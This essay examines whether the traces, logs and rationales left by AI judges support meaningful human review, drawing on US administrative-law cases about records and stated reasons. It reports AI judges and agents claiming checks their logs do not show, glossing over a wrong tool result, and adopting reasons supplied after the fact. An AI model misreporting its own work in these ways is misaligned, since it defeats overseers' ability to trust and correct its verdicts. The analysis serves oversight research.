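# Can evidence trails from AI evaluators support meaningful review by human overseers?

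## AI judges and the records they leave

An AI judge is an AI model that evaluates something, such as another model's answer, a change to a program or a legal claim, and returns a verdict or a score. Most AI judges are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that follow written instructions about what to look for. Human raters used to do this job, and AI judges are still usually measured against human ratings. But *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that people are slow and expensive and often disagree. Older automatic metrics, which compare an output with a reference text or a fixed rule, work poorly on open-ended tasks.

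An AI judge often leaves a record of what it read, which checks it ran and why it decided as it did. A person with no time to redo the work might read that record instead. How much the person could learn depends first on the kind of judge, because some leave almost nothing to read and others leave a long file of commands and results.

### Kinds of AI judge

The simplest AI judge scores a single answer. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks the model to write a step-by-step analysis of a response, then rate it from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. If the judge also has a reference answer, it only has to compare two texts, which many models do about as well as people. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 models and three human experts grade the same 1,994 answers against references. They measured agreement with Cohen's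 kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The humans' agreement with one another averaged 0.801, and 27 of the 54 models scored within the normal human range or above it.

Other judges compare two answers and pick the better one or declare a tie. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, grades office work partly this way. Under its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm draws a judge from a panel of three models, gives it two sets of files made for the same task, and turns the results of many comparisons into ratings like those used in chess.

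A rubric judge works through a list of criteria and returns true or false for each. Software then combines the answers into one number. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the formula:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k \,[z_k = \text{True}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $z_k$ is the verdict on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion; the square bracket counts as 1 for a true verdict and 0 for a false one. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault and takes points off. Only positive weights enter the denominator, so a response with every merit and no fault scores 1. Splitting a judgment into small yes-or-no items makes it easier to inspect, but the verdicts on those items can still be wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested judges on rubric items for research and coding tasks and found substantial noise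 even in frontier models. Checking several criteria in one call saved effort but somewhat reduced accuracy, and majority voting gave diminishing returns.

All of these judges can work from a fixed set of material. You et al. write such a judge as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where the verdict $\hat{y}$ depends only on the thing under evaluation, $x$, and the supplied context, $C$. This limits what the judge can check, since a code change can look complete and still fail when run. In one Artificial Analysis benchmark, the rubric judges see only the submitted work, and their instructions tell them not to fail an item merely because they cannot open a source that the work cites.

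A tool-using judge can gather evidence before it gives a verdict. At each step $t$ it chooses an action $a_t$, such as running a test or opening a file, based on the information it has so far, $s_t$. It adds the result $o_t$ to that information and repeats until it stops and gives a verdict. You et al. call this "Agent-as-a-Judge". They compared five such judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains, but the benchmarks mostly measured how well judges predict which of two answers people prefer, and running tests should help more on other tasks. Such judges also appeal to reviewers because every action and result can go into the record.

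As *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes, an AI judge may return only a score, and a reward model, which learns to score from training examples instead of following written criteria, usually gives no explanation.

### Where the verdicts go

Benchmarks are the most visible use of AI judges. GDP.pdf, a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, has 100 tasks based on long professional documents, with 1,275 criteria in total. Each model attempts every task five times, which produces 6,375 AI verdicts per model. A person who spent two minutes on each verdict would need more than five working weeks to recheck one model. The judge does not receive the source documents, so a person who also wanted to check the criteria would have to read some of the benchmark's 4,592 pages. The choice of judge also matters a little. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that when it upgraded its grader models in August 2026, rankings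 largely held but scores rose slightly, which it attributed to more robust grading.

In training, developers feed the verdicts back to the model as rewards. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small run with about 320 training prompts, an average of 7.4 criteria per prompt, five passes over the data, and a judging bill of about $12. Even with one response per prompt in each pass, that is about 12,000 verdicts at a tenth of a cent each. No human check could cost so little, and the training program acts on each verdict long before anyone could look at it. The effects of mistaken verdicts stay in the trained model. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges, and its scores varied substantially with the choice of judge alone.

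AI judges also monitor agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that an OpenAI monitor had covered tens of millions of coding runs inside the company over five months. About 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests, triggered a moderate-severity alert and went to staff for review. Through these alerts, staff saw at most about one run in ten thousand. Since August 2026, on several subscription plans, new sessions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, have by default sent each action to an automated classifier instead of asking the user to approve it.

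Arbitration is the exception, because a person reviews every case. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit provider of private dispute resolution, opened its "AI arbitrator" to two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, as it announced in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Both parties must agree to use it. The association's explainer, *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, describes the process. The parties submit claims and evidence and confirm that the system has summarized them correctly. The system then analyzes the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with citations to the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary, and issues it. The parties never see the draft, so they cannot tell how much the human changed. The association says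 in *Introducing the AAA® AI Arbitrator* that the human remains responsible for the final award.

The system's purpose is to save time and money, which limits rechecking. According to the explainer, cases will be resolved 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) gives the association's reduction in case length as 60–75 days to 30–45. An arbitrator who worked through every document afresh would lose much of those savings. How arbitrators behave in practice is not yet known. As of March 2026, the system had not produced its first award, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

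### What a trace contains

A trace is everything that the model and the surrounding software recorded while an AI judge reached one verdict. Its parts have different authors.

| Part of the trace | Who writes it |
|---|---|
| Inputs: the work under evaluation, the criteria, any reference material | People or other programs supply them; software stores a copy |
| Tool calls and results | The model requests a call; software carries it out and records the request and the result |
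| Reasoning text | The model, as it works |
| Rationale: the stated reasons for the verdict | The model |
| Verdict or score | The model |

Software writes the log as events happen. Everything else in the record of the judge's conduct is the model's own account, and a model can write that it checked something when it did not. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, had AI agents solve arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes returned wrong values. The agents were not judges, but their traces have much the same parts. In 3 of 30 traces from one model, Claude Opus 4.8, the text contained a phrase such as "double-check" although the log contained no repeated calculation. The model may have redone the arithmetic without the calculator, in which case the claim was true but the log could not confirm it.

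The reasoning text can also be incomplete. In another of these traces, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the model continued with 6 without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. Some reasoning is missing from the trace because the model does not return it.

### A bug fix and five requirements

An invented case will help to keep several problems apart. A program that saves users' files keeps crashing, and a coding agent has written a fix. An AI judge with access to tools must decide whether the fix meets five requirements:

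1. The crash no longer happens.
2. Files from older versions still open.
3. An interruption during saving causes no data loss.
4. Saving takes no longer than before.
5. The program's existing tests still pass.

The judge passes the fix and writes in its rationale that it tested all five requirements and that the fix met each one. The log contains one test each for requirements one, two, four and five, all with good results, but none for requirement three.

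Whether the verdict is right depends on the code. If the fix protects users' data, the verdict is correct but comes with an untrue sentence. If an interruption can destroy a half-saved file, the rubric score should have been 0.8 instead of 1, assuming the five requirements carry equal weight. The score should have been zero under the rule in FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark in which an attempt that fails any "blocking" requirement scores zero, if data loss counts as blocking. The trace does not show whether the fix protects the data, but running the missing test would largely settle the question.

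A separate question is how faithful the rationale is, meaning the degree to which its stated reasons actually produced the verdict. If the log is right, the rationale is unfaithful about requirement three, because a test that never ran could not have contributed to the verdict. Perhaps the judge read the saving code and concluded that it looked safe, or relied on the coding agent's own summary. Either way, it gave a reason for a decision it had reached on other grounds, which is called post-hoc rationalization. The rationale may also be unfaithful about the other four requirements. Those tests ran and succeeded, but the judge might have approved the fix whatever they returned, and a log cannot rule that out.

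So far we have trusted the log. Suppose instead that the judge ran the interruption test in a separate process that the logging software did not cover. Then the rationale is true, and the log is misleading because it has no entry for the test. A missing entry is evidence that nothing happened only if the log is complete, meaning that it holds everything it should. Completeness is different from integrity, which means that nobody has altered the entries since the software wrote them. A log with perfect integrity can still lack a test that the software never recorded.

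A reviewer, the person who examines the verdict through its trace, could easily find the discrepancy in this case because the rationale makes five claims and the trace shows only four tests. It would be much harder to find with hundreds of commands in the log or thousands of verdicts in the queue. Finding it would show the reviewer that one statement in the rationale is unsupported, but not that the fix loses data, so rejecting the fix on that ground alone might throw away good work.

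Review is meaningful here if it would change the outcome when the verdict is wrong and preserve it when the verdict is right. Reviewers who approve everything or reject everything fail this test. An approval rate alone is weak evidence of meaningful review. Users of Claude Code approved 97% of the actions it asked permission for, which could mean that the users were careless or that the actions were safe. To find out, Anthropic had an outside vendor plant one plainly dangerous command in each session of 1,053 paid testers, as it reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was comparing people with its own product, and testers in a practice environment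 had less to lose than developers with real files, but a catch rate this low is hard to explain by the setting alone.

The catch rate, the share of wrong verdicts that a reviewer recognizes as wrong, is only half of what matters. The other half is false alarms, the correct verdicts that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Let $w$ be the share of verdicts that are wrong, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the share of correct verdicts that the reviewer rejects. If rejecting a verdict simply reverses it, the share of wrong outcomes after review is

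$$w(1-c) + (1-w)f$$

Suppose a judge errs in 5% of cases, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors but also rejects 5% of the correct verdicts. The review removes 3 errors in every 100 verdicts and adds 4.75, so the error rate rises from 5% to 6.75%. The more accurate the judge, the fewer correct verdicts a reviewer can reject before review adds more errors than it removes. In the bug-fix case, a reviewer can avoid a false alarm with little effort by running the interruption test before overturning the verdict.

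## How courts review a decision from its record

Appeals courts work much like a person who checks an AI judge. They did not hear the witnesses or carry out the studies, they have no time to repeat the work, and they must decide from a file whether someone else's decision should stand. American administrative law has detailed rules for how courts review the work of government agencies in this way. Its central statute, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, directs courts to consider "the whole record" and to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

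### What enters the record

Justice Marshall set out the basic rule, that courts review a decision on the record the official had when making it, in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). The Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for a six-lane highway through a park in Memphis. The law allowed this only if no "feasible and prudent" alternative existed, and the Secretary never explained why he thought none did. When residents and conservation groups sued, the government defended the decision with sworn statements prepared for the lawsuit, and two lower courts relied on them. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the district court to review everything that had been before the Secretary when he decided.

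The rule also limits the people who challenge a decision. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), a federal bank regulator had refused to license a new bank. An appeals court found his reasons unclear and ordered a trial at which the applicants could offer new evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that order, holding that review should focus on the record that already existed.

For an AI judge, the equivalent record is the inputs and tool call results it had before it gave its verdict. If a reviewer runs a new test a week later, the result is evidence about the code, but not about how well the judge evaluated it. Courts separate these two questions partly because Congress gave the decision to the agency and not to them. A company reviewing its own AI judge has no such reason to ignore a new test, and it usually cares more about whether the verdict is right than about whether the judge had good grounds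 for it.

The record that a court reviews includes opinions that the decision-maker rejected. *Universal Camera Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1951) began with a dispute over whether a company had fired an employee for testifying at a Board hearing. The examiner who heard the witnesses recommended dismissing the case, but the Board disagreed and ordered the company to take the employee back. An appeals court thought it had to ignore the examiner's report. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the report was part of the record and that judges should give it whatever weight it deserved. Some developers run an AI judge several times and take the majority verdict. By the same reasoning, the trace should include the outvoted verdicts, which would help a reviewer decide where to look first.

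Courts can accept evidence without seeing everything behind it. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Biestek v. Berryhill*, an expert on jobs testified in a benefits case but refused to hand over the survey data behind the testimony. The Court held that the refusal did not automatically disqualify the testimony. The ruling gives little support for accepting an AI judge's report of a test without the test's output, because software can easily save that output.

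In another respect, a trace can hold more than a court would see. Courts usually avoid asking how an official thought a matter through. Marshall wrote that if the official made findings at the time, a challenger needs a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior before questioning the official about that thinking. No such rule protects an AI judge's reasoning text, so a reviewer can read the deliberation, or at least the model's account of it, along with the result.

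### What the decider must explain

An explanation can be short. In *Camp* the regulator wrote that he could not find a need for another bank, and he listed the deposits of five institutions already serving the area. The Court thought the explanation curt but adequate, because it gave the reason for the refusal, which a court could check against the record.

The most influential account of what makes an explanation bad comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm* decision of 1983. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It normally acts arbitrarily if it

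- relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider,
- entirely fails to consider an important aspect of the problem,
- gives an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or
- reaches a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of view.

The case arose when the federal road safety agency withdrew a rule that required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency had concluded that drivers would detach the automatic belts, so the rule would save few lives. That conclusion justified no longer accepting detachable belts, but it did not justify giving up on airbags, which the agency still considered effective. The agency's statement did not discuss requiring airbags alone. The Court found the withdrawal arbitrary without deciding whether an airbag rule would be a good idea.

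The Court's review of the seatbelt evidence shows how a reviewer can find a fault without taking over the decision. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. The agency discounted the surveys because the cars would not start with the belt undone and their buyers were not typical. The justices accepted this as a matter for experts, but objected that the agency had overlooked a difference between the two kinds of belt. Once someone reattaches an automatic belt, it keeps working until someone detaches it again. This could matter a good deal for the many people who wore seatbelts only some of the time. A careful reader of the file could notice this gap without any training in road safety.

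European Union law treats giving reasons as a duty separate from reaching a lawful decision. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a study of what decision records should contain, finds this duty in Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The EU's Court of Justice requires an institution to disclose its reasoning clearly and unequivocally. If it doesn't, its decision has a procedural defect, whether or not the decision was lawful in substance. American courts tend to combine the two questions, since they read the explanation to find out whether the choice was rational. The European approach suits the review of AI judges better, because an AI judge can give a bad rationale for a correct verdict. But a duty to give clear reasons would do little by itself to restrain a language model, which can write clear reasons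 for any verdict, including a wrong one.

American courts used to demand less. In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld an agency's action merely because its lawyers could suggest a plausible justification. *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026) argues that the current justices could return to a similar standard, since the wording of the 1946 statute gives little support for *State Farm*. Pierce hopes they will not, and notes that in 2025 they unanimously relied on an agency's duty to explain a change of position.

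Shapiro and Murphy (2016), in *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable*, complain that agencies cannot know which point a court will find important years later, so they spend time and money on exhaustive, impenetrable explanations. An AI judge could write such explanations for almost nothing. Demanding fuller reasons might therefore give the reviewer much more to read but no more evidence.

### How strongly the reviewer defers

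The standard of review is how strongly a reviewer presumes that the original decision was correct. American courts use several.

| Standard | What the reviewer asks | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh review ("de novo") | What is the right answer? | Questions of law |
| Clear error | Does all the evidence leave a firm conviction that the decider made a mistake? | A trial judge's findings of fact |
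| Substantial evidence | Could a reasonable person reach this finding on the whole record? | An agency's findings after a formal hearing |
| Arbitrariness or abuse of discretion | Did the decider consider the relevant factors and avoid a clear error of judgment? | Other agency choices; a trial judge's rulings on what evidence to admit |

A reviewer who defers to the original decision-maker must still read the whole record. Before *Universal Camera*, many courts upheld the labor board whenever they found some evidence on its side, however much there was on the other. Critics complained that judges needed to read only half the case. Congress changed the law, and the Court held that judges must also consider whatever in the record "fairly detracts" from the evidence for the decision. They still may not replace the board's choice between two reasonable views with their own.

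A reviewer of traces can easily slip into the older practice. Requirement two in the bug-fix case was that files from older versions still open. Suppose the log showed that the test for this requirement failed on the first run and passed on the second. A reviewer who only matched each claim in the rationale to a passing test would find support for requirement two and move on. The reviewer would see the failure only by also looking for evidence against the verdict.

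Courts give three reasons for deferring to a trial judge's findings of fact, and *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), which FindLaw reproduces, contains versions of all of them. A woman had applied to run a town's recreation program and lost to a less experienced man. One issue was whether the hiring committee had asked only her how her spouse felt about the job. A committee member testified that she had made a "comment" to the man about his wife. The trial judge, who heard the testimony, took the comment as a joke, but the appeals court, which had only the transcript, took it seriously. The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge because a transcript doesn't record tone of voice. It added that trial judges become expert at finding facts, and that repeating their work would take a lot of resources and probably add little accuracy. These last two reasons apply even when all the evidence is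 in documents, so appeals courts must defer in those cases too.

In *U. S. Bank N. A. v. Village at Lakeridge, LLC* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court framed the general question as which court is "better suited" to decide an issue. A man had bought a $2.76 million claim against a bankrupt company for $5,000 from a seller represented by his romantic partner, and the courts had to decide whether the two had dealt with each other as strangers would. The answer depended on the details of one relationship, so the Court left the question to the bankruptcy judge who had heard the evidence. Appeals judges would normally have decided it afresh if the answer would have clarified the law for other cases.

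The three reasons for deference apply unequally to an AI judge. Having seen the evidence gives the judge little advantage. If it worked from a fixed set of texts, the reviewer can read them too, and if it used tools to run tests, the log should contain the results. Expertise has to be measured for each kind of task. The models that matched human graders in the test by Han and colleagues deserve some deference when they grade answers against a reference, but that result doesn't justify deferring to them on other questions, such as data loss. The time needed to repeat the work is the strongest of the three reasons, because people use AI judges when they don't have time to do the job themselves.

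### When the record is too thin

Courts treat a decision-maker who explained too little differently from one who investigated too little. In *Camp*, the appeals court objected only that the regulator had explained his decision badly. The remedy was to get more explanation from him, by affidavit or testimony, not to hold a new trial. If his finding could not stand on the existing record, the court had to cancel the decision and send it back to him for further consideration (a remand). Courts may find the facts themselves only in narrow circumstances, chiefly when an agency has ruled on an individual case using inadequate fact-finding procedures.

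A decision-maker who writes a fuller explanation later may be inventing it. American courts generally refuse to uphold a decision on grounds first offered afterwards, a rule associated with *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). Marshall allowed the Secretary to prepare findings after the decision because none had been made at the time, but warned the lower court to view them critically.

Shapiro and Murphy describe a common practice in which a court remands an agency's action because the explanation is defective, but leaves the action in force while the agency corrects the explanation. This makes sense when the action is probably sound and cancelling it would do harm. A team might likewise keep a software fix in a test version while the AI judge runs a missing check, but it would be unwise to release the fix to users if that check concerns the loss of their files.

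### The bug fix under each standard

The AI judge in the bug-fix case claimed to have tested five requirements, but the log contains tests of only four. Under fresh review, the reviewer gives the AI judge's verdict no weight, reads the code, tests all five requirements and makes a new decision.

Under the clear-error standard, the reviewer would have to assess two findings separately. If the log is complete, the statement that the judge tested requirement three is plainly wrong. But the finding that an interruption causes no data loss might stand. The code for saving files is in the record, and if it looks sound, the reviewer may have no firm conviction that the judge was mistaken.

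Greater deference makes the error still harder to correct. In March 2026 the Supreme Court confirmed a very deferential form of substantial-evidence review for asylum cases. As the law firm Quarles explains in *Supreme Court Clarifies Standard of Review for Asylum Persecution Determinations*, a court may overturn the agency's finding on persecution only if any reasonable adjudicator would have to reach the opposite conclusion, even when nobody disputes the underlying facts. A missing test would not force a reviewer to conclude that the fix loses data, so under this standard the verdict would stand even if the fix does lose data.

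The list in *State Farm* fits the case better. The judge gathered no test results on an important aspect of the problem, and its explanation contradicts the log. Either fault is enough for a reviewer to set the verdict aside without first deciding whether the fix is safe. A remand should then name the missing test rather than ask for a fuller explanation, because the judge investigated too little and could write a persuasive paragraph about requirement three without running any test.

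### What courts have besides the record

Written records work as well as they do in court partly because the losing side searches them for mistakes, so judges rarely have to do so alone. In *Overton Park*, for example, the challengers proposed routes north and south of the park and two ways of building a tunnel under it. Pierce notes that agencies must also respond to well-supported public criticism before a rule becomes final. Objections are therefore already in the record when a court reviews it.

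AI judges seldom face an opponent of this kind, and when they do, the opponent tends to notice only the errors that hurt its side. A developer whose model gets a low benchmark score may study the verdicts and object, but has little reason to report a score that is too high. In the bug-fix case, nobody would complain about a mistaken pass, because the pass favors the coding agent and the users do not know that a decision was made. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator handles disputes between two opposed parties, but they never see the draft award, so they cannot point out its flaws to the human arbitrator.

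Judicial review also assumes a reviewer who can follow the argument. *Universal Camera* concedes that no wording of the standard can make review reliable, and that the system ultimately depends on able judges and on informed criticism of their work by the legal profession. A reviewer of AI verdicts may be less proficient in the subject than the model, and outsiders rarely get to read the traces or criticize the reviews. Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* describes a related problem in organizations where some people set goals, others write the criteria and others apply them. Each group depends on explanations from the others, and a model that nobody can fully explain disrupts that exchange and makes it harder to tell whether the criteria will work in unusual cases. Strandburg also argues that much about such a tool, including its design and how people use it,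 can still be explained, and that these explanations provide part of what the groups need.

An official whose decision a court overturns must redo the work and may have to answer to superiors or voters. Brandes quotes the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which the person giving the account "may face consequences". An AI judge faces none, and being overruled by a reviewer does not make it more careful later. The people who built or deployed it can face consequences. They also have an advantage over any court, because if they find the cause of an error, they can correct the AI judge's instructions once for every later case. But this happens only if someone passes the reviewer's findings on to them.

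The power to remand is the easiest to reproduce of the things courts rely on. A developer can rerun an AI judge in minutes, whereas the agency in *State Farm* had to reopen a national regulation. But a bare rerun is not much use, since the judge may skip the same test again or reach a different verdict by chance. During training, a remand also usually comes too late, because the training program has already acted on the verdict.

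### Whether to defer to AI-assisted decisions

In *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, Judge Scott Schlegel sees a strong argument for appeals courts to review decisions afresh if trial judges begin to use generative AI. This review would cover every part of the decision, including findings of fact, rulings on evidence and awards of damages. He argues that a human judge can explain how they weighed the evidence, but nobody can look inside an AI system to see why it recommended an outcome, and the training data that might have biased it is usually unavailable. He adds that the traditional reasons for deference, such as the trial judge's chance to observe the witnesses, may no longer apply.

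Schlegel's argument about the reasons for deference is persuasive. If a model assessed the testimony by reading a transcript, the appeals court can read the same transcript. Fresh review has another advantage that Schlegel does not stress. The reviewer need not believe the stated reasons, so it matters much less whether they were the real ones. But fresh review does not add missing evidence to the record. Someone who rereads the bug-fix trace without deference will still find no interruption test in it and must run one.

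*Anderson* offers an alternative to treating all AI-assisted decisions alike. In that case, the trial judge announced the result and then asked the winning side's lawyer to draft the detailed findings. The Supreme Court had criticized judges for copying such drafts word for word, but saw no need for stricter review here. The judge had first laid down the essential findings, the losing side had replied to the draft at length, and the final version differed considerably from it. These facts persuaded the justices that the conclusions were the judge's own. A court could apply the same test to a judge who used AI, and defer only where the judge had evidently made the decision. However, someone would have to compare the AI arbitrator's drafts with the final awards to apply that test to it.

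Schlegel concedes that fresh review would add to the workload of appeals courts and could slow them down. In court the extra work would fall only on decisions that someone appeals. Most AI verdicts have no appeal, so fresh review of everything would mean exactly that. Let the cost of having a person decide a case from the beginning be 1. If the AI judge costs $a$, a deferential reading of its trace costs $d$, and the reviewer decides a share $s$ of the cases afresh, each case costs on average

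$$a + s + (1-s)d$$

When $s = 1$, the cost is $1 + a$, more than it would be without the AI judge. Suppose that the judge costs 0.05 and a deferential reading costs 0.1. The reviewer could then decide at most about 56% of cases afresh and still keep the 35% saving that the arbitration association promises. In practice, a reviewer would work faster with the judge's summary, but would then depend on the judge to have picked out the right material.

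The distinction in *Lakeridge* suggests a way to use fresh review with less work. Some of an AI judge's decisions resemble questions of law, such as whether "no data loss" covers unsaved changes or only files already on the disk. The answer applies to every later verdict under the same requirement, so a person can settle it once, without deferring to the model, and write it into the criteria. For a question about one case, such as whether a particular fix meets the requirement, a reviewer has more reason to start from the AI judge's finding, provided the log contains the test.

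## The legal rule against reasons supplied afterwards

A reviewer who finds a gap in an AI judge's rationale can ask the judge to fill it, and the judge will nearly always produce an answer. Government agencies also tend to give more reasons for a decision once someone sues over it. American courts generally disregard these later reasons, even good ones, and assess the decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted.

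### The Chenery rule

The rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission, which regulates financial markets, was considering their plans to reorganize the company. Under the final plan, preferred shares would become common stock in a new company, and the managers would have ended up with more than 10% of it. The Commission conceded that they had bought openly and at a fair price, but it refused to let them convert their shares as other owners could. It allowed them only what they had paid plus 4% interest. The Commission said it was applying principles courts had already set for people in positions of trust.

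The Court found that those principles did not forbid the purchases. The Commission's lawyers then argued instead that managers control the timing of a reorganization, and that the Commission's long experience with reorganizations justified a strict ban. The justices accepted that the Commission could consider these points. But it had not done so when it made the order, and they had to judge the order by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

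By contrast, if a trial judge reaches the right result for the wrong reason, the appeals court upholds the result, because sending the case back would only produce the same judgment again. The Court explained that agencies are different because Congress has given them choices that judges may not make. A court that upheld an order on a ground the agency never adopted would be making the agency's policy for it. Stack (2007) points out that courts also regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress did not state.

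The rule therefore depends partly on who has the authority to decide. A company that runs its own AI judge may replace a bad reason with a good one and keep the verdict. An outside auditor, hired only to report whether the AI judge applied the company's criteria, is more like the Court.

Justice Black dissented, joined by two colleagues. He thought the Commission's reasons were clear enough and that the Court was merely making it "use more words". Later events partly supported his view. The Commission ruled against the managers again, and the Supreme Court upheld the new order in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* in 1947.

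### New reasons for an old decision

In *Burlington Truck Lines v. United States* (1962), the Supreme Court said that an agency must "disclose the basis" of its action. The Court's decision in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) gives the clearest modern account of what an agency may later add to its stated reasons.

In September 2017, Acting Secretary of Homeland Security Duke ended DACA, a program that protected about 700,000 people from deportation and made them eligible to work. All of them had come to the United States as children. The only reason Duke gave was that the program was unlawful. A district court found this explanation inadequate and gave the department a chance to write a fuller one. In June 2018, Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, responded with a memo in which she left the 2017 decision in place and gave three reasons for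 it. The first was that the program was illegal. The second was that its legality was at least doubtful, so keeping it invited litigation and weakened confidence in the law. The third was a set of policy reasons, such as a preference for leaving relief of this kind to Congress.

According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the department could respond to the district court's ruling by elaborating on its original reason or by making a new decision supported by new reasons. Nielsen had declined to make a new decision, so the Court held her to Duke's reason and disregarded the others. The justices treated doubtful legality as a new ground rather than a weaker version of illegality. An agency might choose to tolerate legal uncertainty, but it presumably has to act if a program breaks the law.

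The Court then found Duke's own reason too narrow to support the decision. The legal objection concerned benefits such as work permits, and Duke had not considered withdrawing those while still protecting people from deportation. The Court compared this to the mistake in *State Farm*, where the agency gave up on airbags because of a problem with seatbelts.

The distinction between elaborating on a reason and adding a new one also applies to the bug-fix case. If the AI judge had written that the code for saving files looked safe, and later pointed out the lines that made it safe, it would have been elaborating. But it wrote that it had tested requirement three. If it now argues from the code that an interruption cannot destroy data, it is giving a new reason for the same conclusion.

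The Court defended the rule by pointing to its practical effects. Requiring a new decision lets the people affected respond to the agency's reasons in good time and makes the agency accountable for those reasons. It also gives the public some confidence that the reasons are not just positions adopted to win a lawsuit. Without the rule, litigants and courts would have to chase "a moving target". Nielsen wrote nine months after the original decision, by which time three courts had found flaws in it. Justice Kavanaugh objected that the rule restrains only lawyers, not the responsible officials. The majority answered that it applies to officials too, because "the problem is the timing, not the speaker".

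The Federalist Society's *Panel Discusses Merits of Chenery* (1999) summarizes further reasons for the rule that two speakers gave at a lawyers' convention. Ron Levin, a law professor, argued that an agency becomes attached to an existing policy and will put forward any rationale that preserves it. Judge Silberman of the federal appeals court in Washington worried more about the reviewers. A judge can ask an agency's lawyer, in a friendly way, whether the agency means to argue a certain point. The lawyer wants to win and says yes, and the judge's own idea becomes the agency's reason. The same can happen when someone asks an AI judge whether it passed the fix because the old file stays in place until the new one is complete. The AI judge may agree even if that wasn't its reason.

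### Timely reasons that were not the real ones

An official can obey the Chenery rule and still hide why the decision came out as it did, and courts mostly accept this. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court considered an order by the Secretary of Agriculture on the rates that livestock agents in Kansas City could charge. The trial court had let the agents question the Secretary in person about how he reached his conclusions, including whom he had consulted and how closely he had studied a record of 1,340 printed pages and thousands of pages of exhibits. The agents also stressed that he had disregarded a memo from one of his own officials that favored them. The Supreme Court said that this questioning should never have happened. It reasoned that judges may not be examined in this way and that officials who decide cases deserve the same respect.

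Under the two rules, a court holds an official to the reasons given at the time and ordinarily does not ask whether they were the official's real reasons. No agency had lost a case under the bad-faith exception in *Overton Park* until the Supreme Court decided *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019).

In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. The only reason his memo gave was that the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Five Supreme Court justices held that the choice was reasonable on the evidence Ross had. A different five, with only Chief Justice Roberts in both majorities, sent the decision back because the stated reason seemed "contrived".

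The announcement mentioned none of this. After opponents sued, Ross filed a second memo disclosing that he had been considering the question for some time, and that his department had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The opponents argued that the record was incomplete, and the government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material. These pages showed that Ross had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was then considering the Voting Rights Act. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first approached two offices that do not enforce the Act. The Justice Department's civil rights staff showed interest only after Ross himself had contacted the Attorney General, and Ross's department contributed heavily to their letter requesting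 the question. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways to supply the data, the Justice Department declined.

The Court stressed that an official may have unstated reasons alongside the stated ones, but in this case the only stated reason did not fit the conduct. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate reason, and that a record will rarely contain enough evidence to show insincerity. WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* quotes Justice Alito, who denied that courts had any authority to ask whether the reasons were Ross's "real reasons". Thomas was probably right about the evidence. The case depended on thousands of pages that existed because officials had to write to one another, which an AI judge working alone does not have to do.

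### Objections to the rule

The most common complaint about the rule is that it is wasteful. In *Regents* the government called a new decision an idle formality, and the second *Chenery* case shows that an agency can lose, rewrite its reasons and get the same result. Silberman told the convention panel that the burden is small and that the rule makes agencies examine a policy before anyone sues. The panel admitted that it lacked the data to settle this. A remand might lead an agency to just repeat itself, or make it so cautious that it abandons a sound decision.

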